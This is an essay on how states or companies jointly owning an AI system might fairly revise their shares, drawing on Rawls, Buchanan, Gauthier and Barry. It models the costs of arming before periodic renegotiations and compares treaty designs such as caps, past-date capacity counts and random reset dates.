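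Outsiders cannot easily tell whether competition is already reducing safety work at AI companies. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Principals in a shared AI would need the same breakdown for each other's outside projects, and would probably find it even harder to get.

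## Is it fair to revise shares, and to revise them by power?

A reset uses up resources and may tempt principals to cut safety, so they need a good reason to hold one. The usual reason is that the old shares have become unfair. It doesn't follow that the new shares should depend on what each principal could get without the agreement.

Philosophers have mostly discussed fairness among people in one society, but the principals here are states and companies. Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, allowed the "persons" in his theory to be nations, firms, churches or teams, but he gave human individuals a certain priority. If he was right, a state's claim to a share comes from the people it represents, and it isn't obvious why a more powerful government should get a larger share.

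### Why revise shares at all

Founders can't foresee what a shared AI will be able to do or who will come to depend on it. Suppose two countries of ten million people each agree to split the AI's value equally. If one grows to 20 million, each of its citizens gets half as much as a citizen of the other. A member that supplied most of the chips at signing may also supply few later. Countries that weren't at the table had no say in the original shares, even if the AI affects them as much as the members.

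Consent also weakens with time. In a letter of September 1789, reproduced by Liberty Fund, Thomas Jefferson argued that one generation has no more authority over the next than one nation has over another. He concluded that every constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". He took the figure from mortality tables, according to which most adults alive at any moment would be dead 19 years later. He later wrote to Kercheval that the constitution itself should provide for revision "at stated periods". Such revisions are periodic resets, but his reasoning wouldn't by itself support one every five years, because most of the people who had consented would still be alive.

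The economist James Buchanan made the point more cautiously in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). People who gave their word may feel bound by it even if they come to think the terms unfair, but their children may not. In his invented example, violations rise from 0.001% of all behaviour to 0.01% as sons replace fathers, with no change in enforcement.

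*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790) is still a good statement of the case against scheduled revision. Madison feared that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each revision would create factions. If people failed to renew the constitution in time, they might have no government. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would expire with them, and "the most violent struggles" would follow between people who wanted the old rights back and people who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached. The uncertainty would also discourage steady work and give the shrewdest and most enterprising people a disproportionate advantage.

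Much of this applies to a shared AI. A principal that can't count on its share after the next reset has less reason to pay for a data centre that will run for 20 years. Madison also held that people who inherit improvements owe something to those who made them. In MacAskill's plan, other countries and companies could buy up to 23% of the equity, so a reset that simply cut their shares would take away something they had paid for. Intelsat's members avoided this problem by capping American votes without changing American ownership.

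Reopening the shares can especially hurt weak members. Suppose a small state has 10% of the votes and 10% of the members' total capacity. If its partners' capacity grows tenfold while its own stays the same, a reset by capacity would leave it with about 1% of the votes, while fixed shares would keep it at 10%.

But fixed shares also preserve whatever advantages the strongest members had at signing. MacAskill gives the US 52% largely because it dominates AI now, and keeping that figure forever would let today's balance of power determine all future shares. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls, who wrote in a later book that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. By that standard, an advantage held at signing is no better a reason for a large share than one gained afterward.

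Madison would still have liked the country to recognise Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on generations that impose unjust burdens on their successors. His objections to letting everything expire and fighting over it again are much weaker when applied to changing shares by a rule the members fixed in advance, because everyone can then predict roughly what they will have.

### The case for revising by power

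Buchanan's argument starts from what he calls the natural distribution, or what each party would end up with in anarchy. As Econlib explains, people in anarchy waste resources, and even lives, on attack and defence. Suppose A would get 10 in anarchy and B would get 2. They agree to disarm and each gains 5, so A has 15 and B has 7. Years later, A comes to believe that anarchy would now give them 6 each. If the agreement collapsed, B would lose only 1 and A would lose 9. A may therefore willingly accept a new division that gives A 13 and B 9.

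The argument has four steps:

1. People who never agreed to the current shares judge them by what they could expect from a new negotiation.
2. What they could expect depends on what each would get in anarchy, so it changes as their relative strength changes.
3. The further the actual shares are from those expectations, the more people break the rules and the harder the rules are to enforce.
4. Those who benefit from the old shares therefore do better to give up part of their advantage by agreement than to risk losing more.

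Buchanan notes that the purely selfish reason to break a rule depends on the chance and severity of punishment, and is no stronger for someone whose share falls short of what a new negotiation would bring. But how far people feel bound by the rule depends on how they judge their shares. If the members of a shared AI judged their shares by fairness instead of strength, unfair shares would cause the violations, and giving more to the strong could make the violations worse.

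The point about enforcement is stronger. Buchanan accepts that a sufficiently determined government can maintain almost any set of rights, but countries that share an AI have no government above them. Like A and B in his example, each country's main way to enforce the agreement would be to threaten to end it. His argument therefore fits a treaty between countries better than the constitution of a single country.

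Even so, Buchanan's example supports only a partial adjustment of shares to power. If A and B split their gains equally on the basis of the new anarchy payoffs, each would get 11. Buchanan's figure of 13 for A goes only halfway there. B's strength also grows on its own in his example. If B had known that a stronger position would bring a better deal, it would have had a reason to build one deliberately and A would have had a reason to respond. Together they could have used up the 10 they had gained by disarming.

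Buchanan deliberately leaves justice out of this part of his theory, so he doesn't claim that the new division would be just. He remarks that rich people who see that their wealth is insecure may use the language of justice to support giving some of it up.

Turning his prediction into a claim about fairness requires a theory such as justice as mutual advantage, the political philosopher Brian Barry's name for the view that just rules are those that leave everybody better off than they would be without an agreement. Rawls traces the idea back to the Greek Sophists, who thought justice was a pact between people of roughly equal power and depended on the balance between them. On this view, a shift in power can change what is just.

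Mutual advantage alone does little to determine the shares, however, because many divisions can leave every principal better off than it would be by itself. The conclusion that a principal should get a larger share for every new missile also depends on a bargaining rule, such as splitting the surplus, and that rule needs its own justification.

### Rawls, Gauthier and Barry on threats

The best-known objection comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999): "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice." Rawls introduces this as an assumption, but he gives a reason for it. Principles of justice have to rank conflicting claims. Trial by combat also ranks them, but people accept principles of justice to avoid settling matters by force and cunning, so the ranking must rest on something other than a party's capacity to "intimidate and coerce".

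Rawls was criticising the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who had used game theory to divide evenings between two musicians who disturb each other. Matthew plays the trumpet and would rather have both of them play at once than neither. Luke plays the piano and would rather have silence than both playing. Matthew therefore has the better threat, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls adds that if Matthew played the drums and didn't care whether Luke was playing, the method would let him play whenever he liked. Matthew's taste for noise doesn't entitle him to more evenings. And if the two men renegotiated by this method every year, Luke would have a reason to improve his own threat, for example by buying a trumpet.

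Rawls's solution is to imagine people choosing principles without knowing who they are, so that nobody can hold out for terms that favour them. Delegates at a real reset, however, would know whom they represented. Rawls was also writing about the basic institutions of a society, so his remark doesn't imply that every bargain in which strength matters is unjust.

David Gauthier's objection to letting shares follow power is harder to dismiss, because he accepts that justice is a matter of mutual advantage. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) still rejects both Buchanan's anarchy and the threat point, which Harsanyi used, as starting points for bargaining. He requires that nobody enter the bargaining with gains made at the others' expense. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, quotes this requirement, known as the proviso, in detail. Nobody may improve their own situation through an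 interaction that worsens someone else's, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Whether a person is worse off depends on what they could have expected if the other party had been absent.

Gauthier's reason is partly practical. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes him on how he would respond if someone seized the products of his labour and then proposed a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

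The proviso distinguishes the ability to walk away from the ability to do harm. In the first worked example, a principal could raise its share from 50 to 60 either by improving its own outside option or by damaging its partner's. With Gauthier's starting point and the same equal split of the gains, improving its own option would still raise its share to 60, but damaging its partner's would leave it at 50.

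Many real threats are harder to classify. Gauthier distinguishes worsening people's situation from failing to improve it, so a country that refuses to sell chips to its partner may be within its rights. The exception for protecting oneself would also let both sides describe their missiles as defensive. Lehning objects more broadly that the talents and resources people bring to the bargain are never subject to agreement, although the outcome depends on them. A country already rich in chips and engineers would keep that entire advantage.

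Brian Barry rejected mutual advantage altogether. *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (Cross, 2001) explains that Barry thought a theory of justice must say what makes rules just, why people would follow them, and how the two are connected. If people accept rules only out of self-interest, self-interest will also lead them to cheat after signing. Gauthier replied that trustworthy people do better in the long run, and that the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Jonathan Wolff pointed out that an agreement can survive some cheating, so whether it is stable is an empirical question.

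Cross regards that dispute as open and finds in Barry's work the deeper point that people expect justice to restrain self-interest. A theory that only organises self-interest more efficiently doesn't do that. Kai Nielsen similarly argues that appeals to mutual advantage can give a rational amoralist a motive but can't show what justice is.

Barry's own test is whether anybody could reasonably reject a rule, assuming that they all want terms the others could accept. Unlike the people in Rawls's thought experiment, they know who they are, and the rule must be justified to those who get least. Richard Arneson objected that this amounts to telling people to follow the moral rules best supported by moral reasons. The test probably can't settle whether shares in an AI should be based on population or contribution. It does seem to rule out basing them on missiles, because people under threat couldn't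 be expected to accept "we could hurt you" as a reason.

### One country grows and the other buys missiles

Suppose two countries equally divide the value of an AI worth 100. Each has ten million people and could get 20 alone. Before the reset, one country's population doubles, which we assume doesn't change what it could get alone. The other country doubles its missiles and can now destroy the growing country's own AI systems, which reduces what the growing country could get alone to zero.

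| Basis for the new shares | Growing country | Arming country |
|---|---|---|
| Outside options, splitting the surplus | 40 | 60 |
| Half of that change, as in Buchanan's example | 45 | 55 |
| Gauthier's proviso, splitting the gains equally | 50 | 50 |
| Equal benefit for every person | 67 | 33 |

Buchanan's reasoning predicts a concession to the arming country but doesn't make the concession fair. Under Gauthier's proviso, the missiles don't affect the shares, but neither do the extra ten million people unless they enable their country to do more by itself. If the extra people raised their country's outside option to 30, it would get 55. Otherwise, its citizens would each have to accept half as much as their neighbours.

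Rawls's and Barry's theories both support something close to the last row, though neither implies it exactly. Rawls allows inequalities that work to everyone's advantage, and applying his principles between countries rather than within one is a further step. People in the arming country could also reasonably ask how the growing country's population doubled. If it had annexed a neighbour, a rule based on population would have rewarded the conquest.

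When shares follow outside options, the growing country does best to buy missiles too. The split would then return to 50-50, but both countries would be poorer by the price of the missiles, and the extra ten million people would still not be taken into account. If shares were instead set to give every person an equal benefit, neither country could have gained at the reset by buying missiles.

### An AI built for citizens and for leverage

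Missiles are an easy case because they do little good in peacetime. Suppose instead that both populations stay the same and one country builds its own AI. The system helps to run hospitals and schools, and it also raises the country's outside option from 20 to 40. The government wanted both effects. If the countries split the surplus, the country that built the AI now gets 60.

On Buchanan's reasoning, all of the new capacity counts, because the country's motive for building it doesn't affect what the country could do alone. Gauthier's proviso also allows the country its 60, provided that it didn't make its partner worse off. But suppose the country bought up scarce chips and so reduced its partner's outside option from 20 to 10. Splitting the surplus would then give the country 65. Gauthier's starting point would arguably bring the country back to 60, if outbidding a partner counts as making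 that partner worse off.

A rule based on need could have the opposite effect. Citizens who already have good AI services need less from the shared system, so their country's share might fall below 50. This result is defensible, but it would discourage governments from providing such services. Under a rule based on contribution, the new AI would count only to the extent that its owner let the shared project use it.

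The two motives are hard to separate because only the government knows what it would have built without a reset. Suppose it would have built a system worth 30 for its hospitals and schools, but built one worth 40 to gain leverage. A rule that counted only the 30 would give the country 55, but the government would have an incentive to claim that it would have built the full 40 anyway.

It seems better to leave the private AI out of the calculation altogether. The country still benefits from its hospitals and schools. It loses only the extra share it would have received for being able to walk away, which would have led it to build more than its citizens needed.

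### Claims and threats

A claim is a reason for a share that doesn't depend on what a principal could do to its partners or without them. Population, need and contribution can all support claims. A reset makes shares fairer by bringing them back into line with claims, but it creates an incentive to arm if it brings them into line with outside options. Members can reset shares to match either one without matching the other.

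The linear rule with threat weight λ can use a claim share, which the members recalculate at every reset, in place of the fixed share. Spending on threat capacity still depends on λ and not on the claims, as long as building capacity doesn't change them. Suppose two countries are equally armed, one has doubled its population, and claims follow population. With λ = 0.2, the larger country's share rises from 50% to 63%, and the two countries waste a total of 10 on arming over an AI worth 100. With λ = 1, which causes the most arming, they waste 50, and the larger country's share stays at 50% despite its additional people.

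The same asset can support both a claim to a share and a threat. The owner of a chip factory has a claim when the factory supplies the shared AI, and can also threaten to stop deliveries. A treaty could give credit for chips delivered but not for the power to withhold them, though a supplier that nobody can replace will probably get something for both.

Governments can also manipulate claims. They could inflate a census or neglect a problem that entitles them to a larger share. If contribution were measured by installed capacity, members might overbuild, as the German coal producers did. These distortions waste resources too, but unlike missiles, additional chips for the shared AI add to what the members divide.

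Members would also disagree about which claims to count, since populous countries would prefer shares based on population and rich ones would prefer shares based on contribution. Rawls described a procedure in 1958 that suits a reset. People meet from time to time to discuss complaints about their institutions, but they first agree on principles for judging those complaints. The principles also bind them at later meetings, so everyone is wary of proposing one that happens to suit them now.

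The procedure works best when nobody can tell whom a principle will favour later. States that share an AI would already know which of them had the most people and which had the most chips, so power would still influence the choice of principle. If that choice were binding, though, power would have its influence mainly at signing and much less at each reset.

### Would shares that ignore power last?

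The most serious reply is that a fair share is worth little if the strong won't respect it. A powerful member that gets too little may leave or try to seize the AI, and the weaker members could end up with less than a hard bargain would have given them. Buchanan's argument is strong here because nobody can compel a powerful state to stay.

The need to keep every principal in the arrangement justifies giving each at least its outside option. In the example with missiles, the arming country could get only 20 alone, so a share of 33 is already enough. A small threat weight may also be justified if some arming is necessary to deter a surprise attack. But neither reason gives a member a better claim than it had before. The others give it a larger share to keep it from leaving, and they could record the extra separately so that it ends when the member's outside option falls.

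The need to keep powerful members doesn't justify rewarding every increase in power. Under a guaranteed minimum, missiles that can only damage a partner would not raise a country's share, and a rival AI would raise it only once the country could get more than 33 alone. The arming country could still threaten to fire its missiles unless it got more, and no sharing rule can prevent that. The members can only refuse to adopt a rule that rewards such threats in advance.

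Shares that follow power have stability problems too, because they fit only as long as the balance of power lasts, and in AI the leader can change within weeks. The UAE left OPEC+ just as the group was about to tie quotas to capacity, while the US stayed in Intelsat after accepting 40% of the votes, although it accounted for more than half of the use. Both countries had other political reasons, so the cases are inconclusive evidence against the idea that states will keep only agreements that match their strength.

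Members who believe a partner extorted its share may also comply grudgingly, as Gauthier expected of anyone who had to bargain after a seizure. In a shared AI project, they could send their weaker engineers or hold back useful data, and the partner might not find out for years.

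## How often to revise, and by what measure

Frequent resets keep shares close to fair, but they also give the principals more occasions to arm. When the principals of a shared AI sign their agreement, they must choose how many years to leave between resets and what the new shares will depend on. Each choice affects the other, since resets that ignore threat capacity can come often without causing much waste.

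### Waste and drift in one model

The following model is an original illustration, not a published result. Two equal principals share an AI that yields value v every year, forever. They discount the future at rate r, so a payment t years away is worth e^(−rt) times its amount today. They have already settled the founding shares. Every T years, a reset fixes the shares for the next T years, and both principals build threat capacity afresh before each reset.

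At each reset they compete only for the AI's value until the next, which is v(1 − e^(−rT))/r. In the basic contest, two equal principals together spend a fraction λm/2 of whatever is at stake. The resets come after T years, 2T years, 3T years and so on, so the present value of all this spending is

waste = [λmv(1 − e^(−rT))/(2r)] × [e^(−rT) + e^(−2rT) + …] = λmv·e^(−rT)/(2r).

The second bracket adds up to e^(−rT)/(1 − e^(−rT)), which cancels the same term in the first.

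Longer intervals reduce waste here only because they postpone the first reset. If the principals also arm before the founding, that adds λmv(1 − e^(−rT))/(2r), and the total becomes λmv/(2r), which doesn't depend on T. Each year of the AI's value is then contested exactly once, so a few large contests waste as much as many small ones. Long intervals therefore save resources only if the principals settled the founding shares without arming.

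The other cost is drift, the growing gap between the shares in force and the shares that would now be fair. Suppose the fair share wanders at random. It is then typically twice as far from its starting point after four years as after one, and the square of the gap grows steadily with time. Suppose also that the harm grows with the square of the gap, because people barely mind small discrepancies but strongly resent large ones. Unfairness then costs q per year for each year since the last reset, so after three years it costs 3q a year. Discounting this cost within one interval and adding up all the intervals gives

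drift cost = q[1/r² − T·e^(−rT)/(r(1 − e^(−rT)))].

The table adds the two costs for v = 1 and r = 5%, which make the AI itself worth v/r = 20.

| Years between resets | q = 0.005, λm = 0.2 | q = 0.005, λm = 1 | q = 0.02, λm = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant revision | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 9.56 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 8.03 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 6.52 | 3.05 |
| 20 | 1.57 | 4.51 | 4.08 |
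| 25 | 1.57 | 3.86 | 4.56 |
| 50 | 1.72 | 2.37 | 6.38 |
| No revision | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

With q = 0.005 and λm = 0.2, the best interval is about 23 years, but members who chose five years instead would lose only about 1% of the AI's value. If λm is 1 instead, resetting shares every five years causes a loss of 8.0, or 40% of the AI's value. The total loss is then lowest at an interval of about 120 years, where it is only 0.005 below the loss from never revising. With q = 0.02 and λm = 0.2, any delay increases the loss, so constant revision is best.

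Constant revision is best whenever q is at least rλmv, which is 0.01 when λm is 0.2. Doubling q from 0.005 to 0.01 therefore cuts the best interval from 23 years to zero. AI progress would double q if it caused ten years' worth of change in the fair shares to happen in five.

Nobody would renegotiate every day, because talks also use up value. If the talks for each reset used up a tenth of a year's value, the best interval in the third case would be about four and a half years, with a total of 2.86. In the first case, the same loss would lengthen the best interval only from 23 to 26 years.

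### What q stands for

The number q converts unfairness into an equivalent loss of value. Choosing it is a moral judgement, because moving a share from one principal to another destroys nothing. If the fair share typically moves by five percentage points in a year, setting q at 0.005 equates a ten-point gap from the fair share with losing 2% of the AI's output that year, and setting it at 0.02 equates the same gap with losing 8%. Someone who thinks shares stay fair because the members agreed to them would set q at zero and never revise. Part of q could be factual, if members who feel cheated hold back data or good engineers, but measuring that wouldn't settle how much the unfairness matters in itself.

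The assumption that the cost of unfairness grows linearly also fails eventually. With q = 0.02, the yearly cost would exceed the AI's entire yearly output after 50 years, so the total of 8.00 for never revising is probably too high.

The model also overstates the benefit of resets that follow power, because it assumes that every reset restores the fair shares. If two equally armed principals started with half each, a reset with λ = 1 would correct nothing, and one with λ = 0.2 would close 80% of the gap. The middle column therefore understates how bad frequent resets are when capacity alone decides the shares.

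### Capacity that lasts

Many weapons, and most chip factories, would last until the next reset. Suppose capacity never wears out and each principal plans its purchases in advance. With λm = 0.2 and resets every five years, each principal builds capacity worth 1.0 before the first reset and nothing afterwards. If capacity had to be rebuilt for every reset, each would spend 0.22 each time. The present value of the waste is 1.56 in both cases. It is the same if only some of the capacity survives, because principals hold more capacity when it lasts longer.

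But the principals now hold four and a half times as much capacity all the time. They have also spent everything before the first reset, so cancelling later resets would save nothing. By contrast, two states that already had that much capacity when they signed would have no reason to add to it. AI chips fall between these extremes, because better chips soon make them less useful.

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose in successive periods how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms can deter an attack, take territory, and influence how the states settle a set of disputed issues. The states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only so far as neither comes to prefer attacking (the "war constraint"). Arming to deter reduces what a state gains from the status quo. A state that gains less from peace is more tempted to attack,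 so its neighbour has to arm more to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the neighbour as well.

Each state in this model knows what the other wants, so the waste doesn't come from misunderstanding. If Fearon is right, two principals who wanted a low λ would have to write it into a treaty and also keep peace attractive enough that neither wanted to attack, which large, lasting arsenals make harder.

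### If one breakdown could decide everything

So far, the stakes have covered only the years before the next reset. Skaperdas also analysed a repeated version of his model in which one war would end the rivalry for good, as in the Los Angeles experiment, but the damage would recur in every later period. If the two sides settle instead, they divide only the current period's output, under the threat of losing everything that comes later. Each side therefore arms before every settlement for a prize that includes the entire future.

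If an AI yields 1 a year, r = 5%, and a breakdown would destroy a fifth of the AI's value, each side spends 4.0 on arming before every reset. With resets five years apart, the AI yields only 4.4 in total between them. By the model's formula, both sides would rather fight once than keep arming whenever resets come less than about 22 years apart. That limit falls to eight years if the fight would destroy half of the AI's value, and to about one year if it would destroy nine tenths.

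Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, explain why a side might be tempted not to settle. If doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow, settling means giving up the chance of a permanent lead. A shared AI could create the same temptation if a principal used its share of the system to design weapons or train a private model before the next reset. A treaty could forbid that use, but partners would have trouble telling such work from ordinary research.

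The same assumption, that the whole future is at stake at every reset, lengthens the best interval in the waste-and-drift model even if nobody fights. With q = 0.005 and λm = 0.2, the loss from resetting every five years rises from 1.8 to 7.3, and the best interval rises from 23 years to about 37. With q = 0.02, the best policy changes from constant revision to a reset about every 16 years.

The most important fact in choosing the interval between revisions is probably whether a breakdown could shut a member out for good. That risk will differ between members, since a company is easier to exclude permanently than a large state.

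### Why states sign short treaties anyway

Governments often choose intervals much shorter than 20 years. According to a study by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos cited in *Networked Nonproliferation*, about half of international security treaties have a limited duration, averaging five years. Her explanation has little to do with shifts in power.

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains until they have tried it. They can sign permanently, or sign for a limited time and then renegotiate using what they have learned. The more uncertain the division is, the more useful a limited term is. Noise, meaning changes in the results that the agreement didn't cause, reduces this benefit because the states learn less from experience. If one of the states sharing an AI got poor results, its partners might not know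 whether its share was too small or its ministries had used the system badly.

Her case study is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 for 25 years and was extended indefinitely by its members in 1995. Some had feared that it would prevent European integration, but experience showed otherwise, according to reading notes on her article, *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011). In a later test on a random sample of agreements, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that states use limited terms more when uncertainty is high or they are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome.

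The 2001 model assumes that renegotiation reflects new information but not changes in bargaining power, so neither side can gain by arming before the talks. The model explains why states would want to revise an agreement, but it leaves out the expense of arming, which could make revision a bad idea. The five-year average is evidence of what governments choose, but they may choose it where arming would gain them little in the talks.

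Her solution also differs from a reset every T years: the parties learn, renegotiate once and then sign for good. In the waste-and-drift model, a single reset causes as much arming as an endless series that starts on the same date, because the single reset puts all of the AI's later value at stake. A permanent agreement after one trial period therefore helps only if the fair shares stop changing once the members understand the system, which seems unlikely for an AI that keeps improving.

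Coffee is a closer parallel, because the export quotas in the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 also determined votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while the fast-growing African producers wanted flexibility. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a permanent agreement would have made the fight over quotas impossible to resolve. With a limited term, each side could accept the shares for a few years. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over the period.

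This fits the result that rarer resets raise the stakes of the founding shares. If the members fight over those shares, they may never sign. We can't tell from this case how much of the African expansion was an attempt to win larger quotas, because demand for African coffee was also rising.

Scheduled talks can also make parties build too little. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) describes this for climate treaties. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut its emissions cheaply, so its partners press it to accept a smaller allowance at the next negotiation. Countries that foresee this invest less, and a series of short agreements can leave them all worse off than having no agreement. The best length for an agreement balances this loss against the difficulty of knowing decades ahead what the limits should be. Members of a shared AI would likewise underinvest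 in their own AI services if resets gave more to members whose services were weak. Longer intervals reduce the incentives to build both too much and too little, since they make the next reset less important to a government deciding what to build now.

The members would not easily agree on how often to reset shares. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. The paper is about exit, but by the same reasoning, a rising state should want early resets and a declining one late resets. The US tried to make Intelsat's interim period as long as possible when it expected its lead to shrink.

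### Shares based on population or contribution

If new shares followed population alone, λ would be zero, and the members could hold resets as often as the cost of talks allowed.

A population formula can deter investments that are worth more than they cost. Suppose two members each have half of the shares, and one could supply a data centre that costs 10 and adds 15 to the value of the shared AI. It would get back only 7.5, so it wouldn't build. Under a contribution formula it would also gain a larger share, which could make building worthwhile. But the same reward could lead it to overbuild, as the German mine owners did. Paying suppliers in money for what they deliver, and leaving the shares alone, would avoid much of both problems.

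Governments would get round a population formula mainly by changing whom they count. They could include citizens abroad, or people in territory that another country claims. A formula based on contributions would be easier to manipulate, because somebody has to price donated chips, data and engineers' time. A member could supply old chips at the price of new ones, or send the shared project engineers it didn't want. These tricks would change members' shares, but they use fewer resources than a second AI programme. The formula still couldn't stop a member from leaving if it would do better alone, so the treaty would also need a guaranteed minimum.

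### Counting capacity at a past date

If the principals can't agree to ignore threat capacity, they could count only what each had on a date that has already passed. Nothing a principal built after that date would affect its share, so rushing to arm before the talks would be pointless. Auditors would also have time to check the figures.

Measuring capacity as of a past date works properly only once. If the principals know that the next reset will count capacity as it stood two years earlier, they will arm before that date instead. In the waste-and-drift model, the present value of the waste doesn't change, because the principals spend two years sooner but spend less, since any gain in share is further away. Choosing the date afterwards would prevent this, though whoever chose it could favour one of the principals. Any past date may also have been unrepresentative, as with the three wartime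 months that OPEC+ meant to use for Iran.

A principal could try to inflate the capacity it had on the counting date. It might claim that it had more chips in storage than it had reported, or argue that a half-built data centre should count because the contracts were already signed. Members would also negotiate with the capacity they had at the time of the talks, so one whose own AI had become much better since the counting date could still threaten to leave.

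### Limiting how far a share can move

Suppose two principals each have half of an AI worth 100, and no reset can change a share by more than five percentage points. A principal that builds no threat capacity still keeps at least 45, so the two together will waste at most 10 on building it, compared with 50 if capacity alone determined the shares.

Shrinking every change reduces waste more than capping the large ones. If the members multiplied each change by a tenth, shares would again stay between 45% and 55%, but the waste would be only 5. That matches the model by Garfinkel and colleagues, in which securing nine tenths of the prize cuts arming by nine tenths. Under a hard limit, a small lead in capacity still changes the shares at the full rate until the change reaches the limit, so the principals compete very hard over a small range.

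Limits of either kind also slow fair corrections. If a member's fair share rose from 50% to 63%, a five-point limit would spread the correction over three resets, or 15 years at five-year intervals. The limit could also raise the stakes if each reset starts from the last one's result, because a principal that wins five points keeps them until somebody wins them back.

A fixed ceiling, like Intelsat's 40% cap on American votes, stops rewarding the largest member once that member reaches it, but does nothing about competition among the others.

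A strong member that had reached its limit could ask for something other than shares, such as guaranteed computing time or the right to host the next data centre. It could also help an ally gain five points of its own. The treaty would have to count such benefits toward the limit and treat close allies as one member when applying it. Members would then argue over who counts as a close ally.

### Inspected limits on capacity

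The principals could also limit threat capacity itself. If two principals in the basic contest agree to build no more than 10 units each, they waste 20 instead of 50. Each still has a reason to cheat, because the best reply to a partner with 10 units is to build 21.6. A principal that did so would get 68% of the AI and gain 6.8 after subtracting the extra capacity. If inspectors caught half of all breaches, a penalty of about 14 would deter cheating.

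A stricter limit is harder to enforce. At one unit each, the waste falls to 2, but a principal that secretly builds 9 units gets 90% of the AI and gains 32. The same inspectors would then need a penalty of 64. Part of this effect comes from the flaw in the ratio formula that Hirshleifer criticised. But Fearon's war constraint supports the same conclusion, because states can disarm only so far before one would profit from a surprise attack. A moderate limit with good inspection would probably hold better than a strict one with poor inspection.

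The easiest way for members to get round a limit is to build up something it doesn't cover, so a ban on stockpiling chips might lead them to buy control of chipmakers. Inspectors would also have access to commercial and military secrets, which is another reason for them to check only that banned training has stopped and not to rank members' models.

### Resets on unannounced dates

A principal can't time a buildup of threat capacity to just before the talks if it doesn't know when they will be. Suppose the principals hold a public lottery each month, with a 1-in-60 chance of triggering a reset, so that resets come every five years on average. A principal that wanted an advantage would have to keep its threat capacity ready all the time.

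Random reset dates don't necessarily save money. In the waste-and-drift model with q = 0.005 and λm = 0.2, switching from a fixed five-year interval to a random one with the same average raises the total cost from 1.80 to 2.00. Some resets come almost immediately, which brings the waste forward, and others come so late that the shares drift. Random dates do reduce the amount of threat capacity. Keeping a cluster of chips free for a whole year costs about twelve times as much as for a month, so the same money supports far fewer chips. There would also be no deadline to skip safety tests for, which may be the best argument for random dates.

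The drawback is that members would not know when the next reset was coming. After each reset, there would be an 18% chance of another within a year and a 13% chance of none for ten years. Madison's complaint about laws that expire would apply even more strongly, because a member deciding whether to pay for a data centre could not know how long its share would last.

The lottery that sets the reset date would have to be impossible to predict or rig, since a principal that learned the date a few months early would be the only one able to rush to build threat capacity before the reset. The principals might also agree to postpone a reset that came at a bad moment. After that, each would have a reason to build capacity and ask for a delay until that capacity was ready.

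### Lobbying over the formula

All of these designs assume that the members will not try to change the rules. If they can reopen the formula at each reset, they will compete over it, even when the formula ignores weapons. Suppose one country would get 60% under a population formula and 40% under a contribution formula, and its partner the reverse. Each would engage in rent-seeking in Tullock's original sense, spending money on studies, lawyers, favours to undecided members and publicity campaigns to get the formula it preferred.

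Contests over the formula could waste as much as arming does. With m = 1, a contest over which formula to use, with 20 percentage points at stake, is mathematically the same as a contest in threat capacity with λ = 0.2. With resets every five years, the present value of the waste is 1.56 for an AI worth 20. A treaty that set λ at zero but let the members renegotiate the formula at each reset would therefore shift spending from arms to lobbying. That would still be an improvement, because lobbying is much less dangerous and, unlike arms, can't be used to fight a war if a guaranteed minimum share tempts a member to start one.

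Choosing the formula once and for all doesn't avoid the expense by itself, because the members would fight harder over it at the founding, with the whole future at stake. Delaying when the formula takes effect would help. A country can be fairly sure which formula would favour it next year, but not which would favour it in 20 years, when its population and chip industry may be quite different. It has less reason to spend when it is less sure which formula would favour it. The members could therefore adopt the formula at the founding, phase it in over several resets, and require a large majority to change it.

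Requiring a large majority would also make it hard to change a formula that has become unfair. A member that gained from it would need to win over only a few others to block any reform, so lobbying would shift from changing the formula to defending it.
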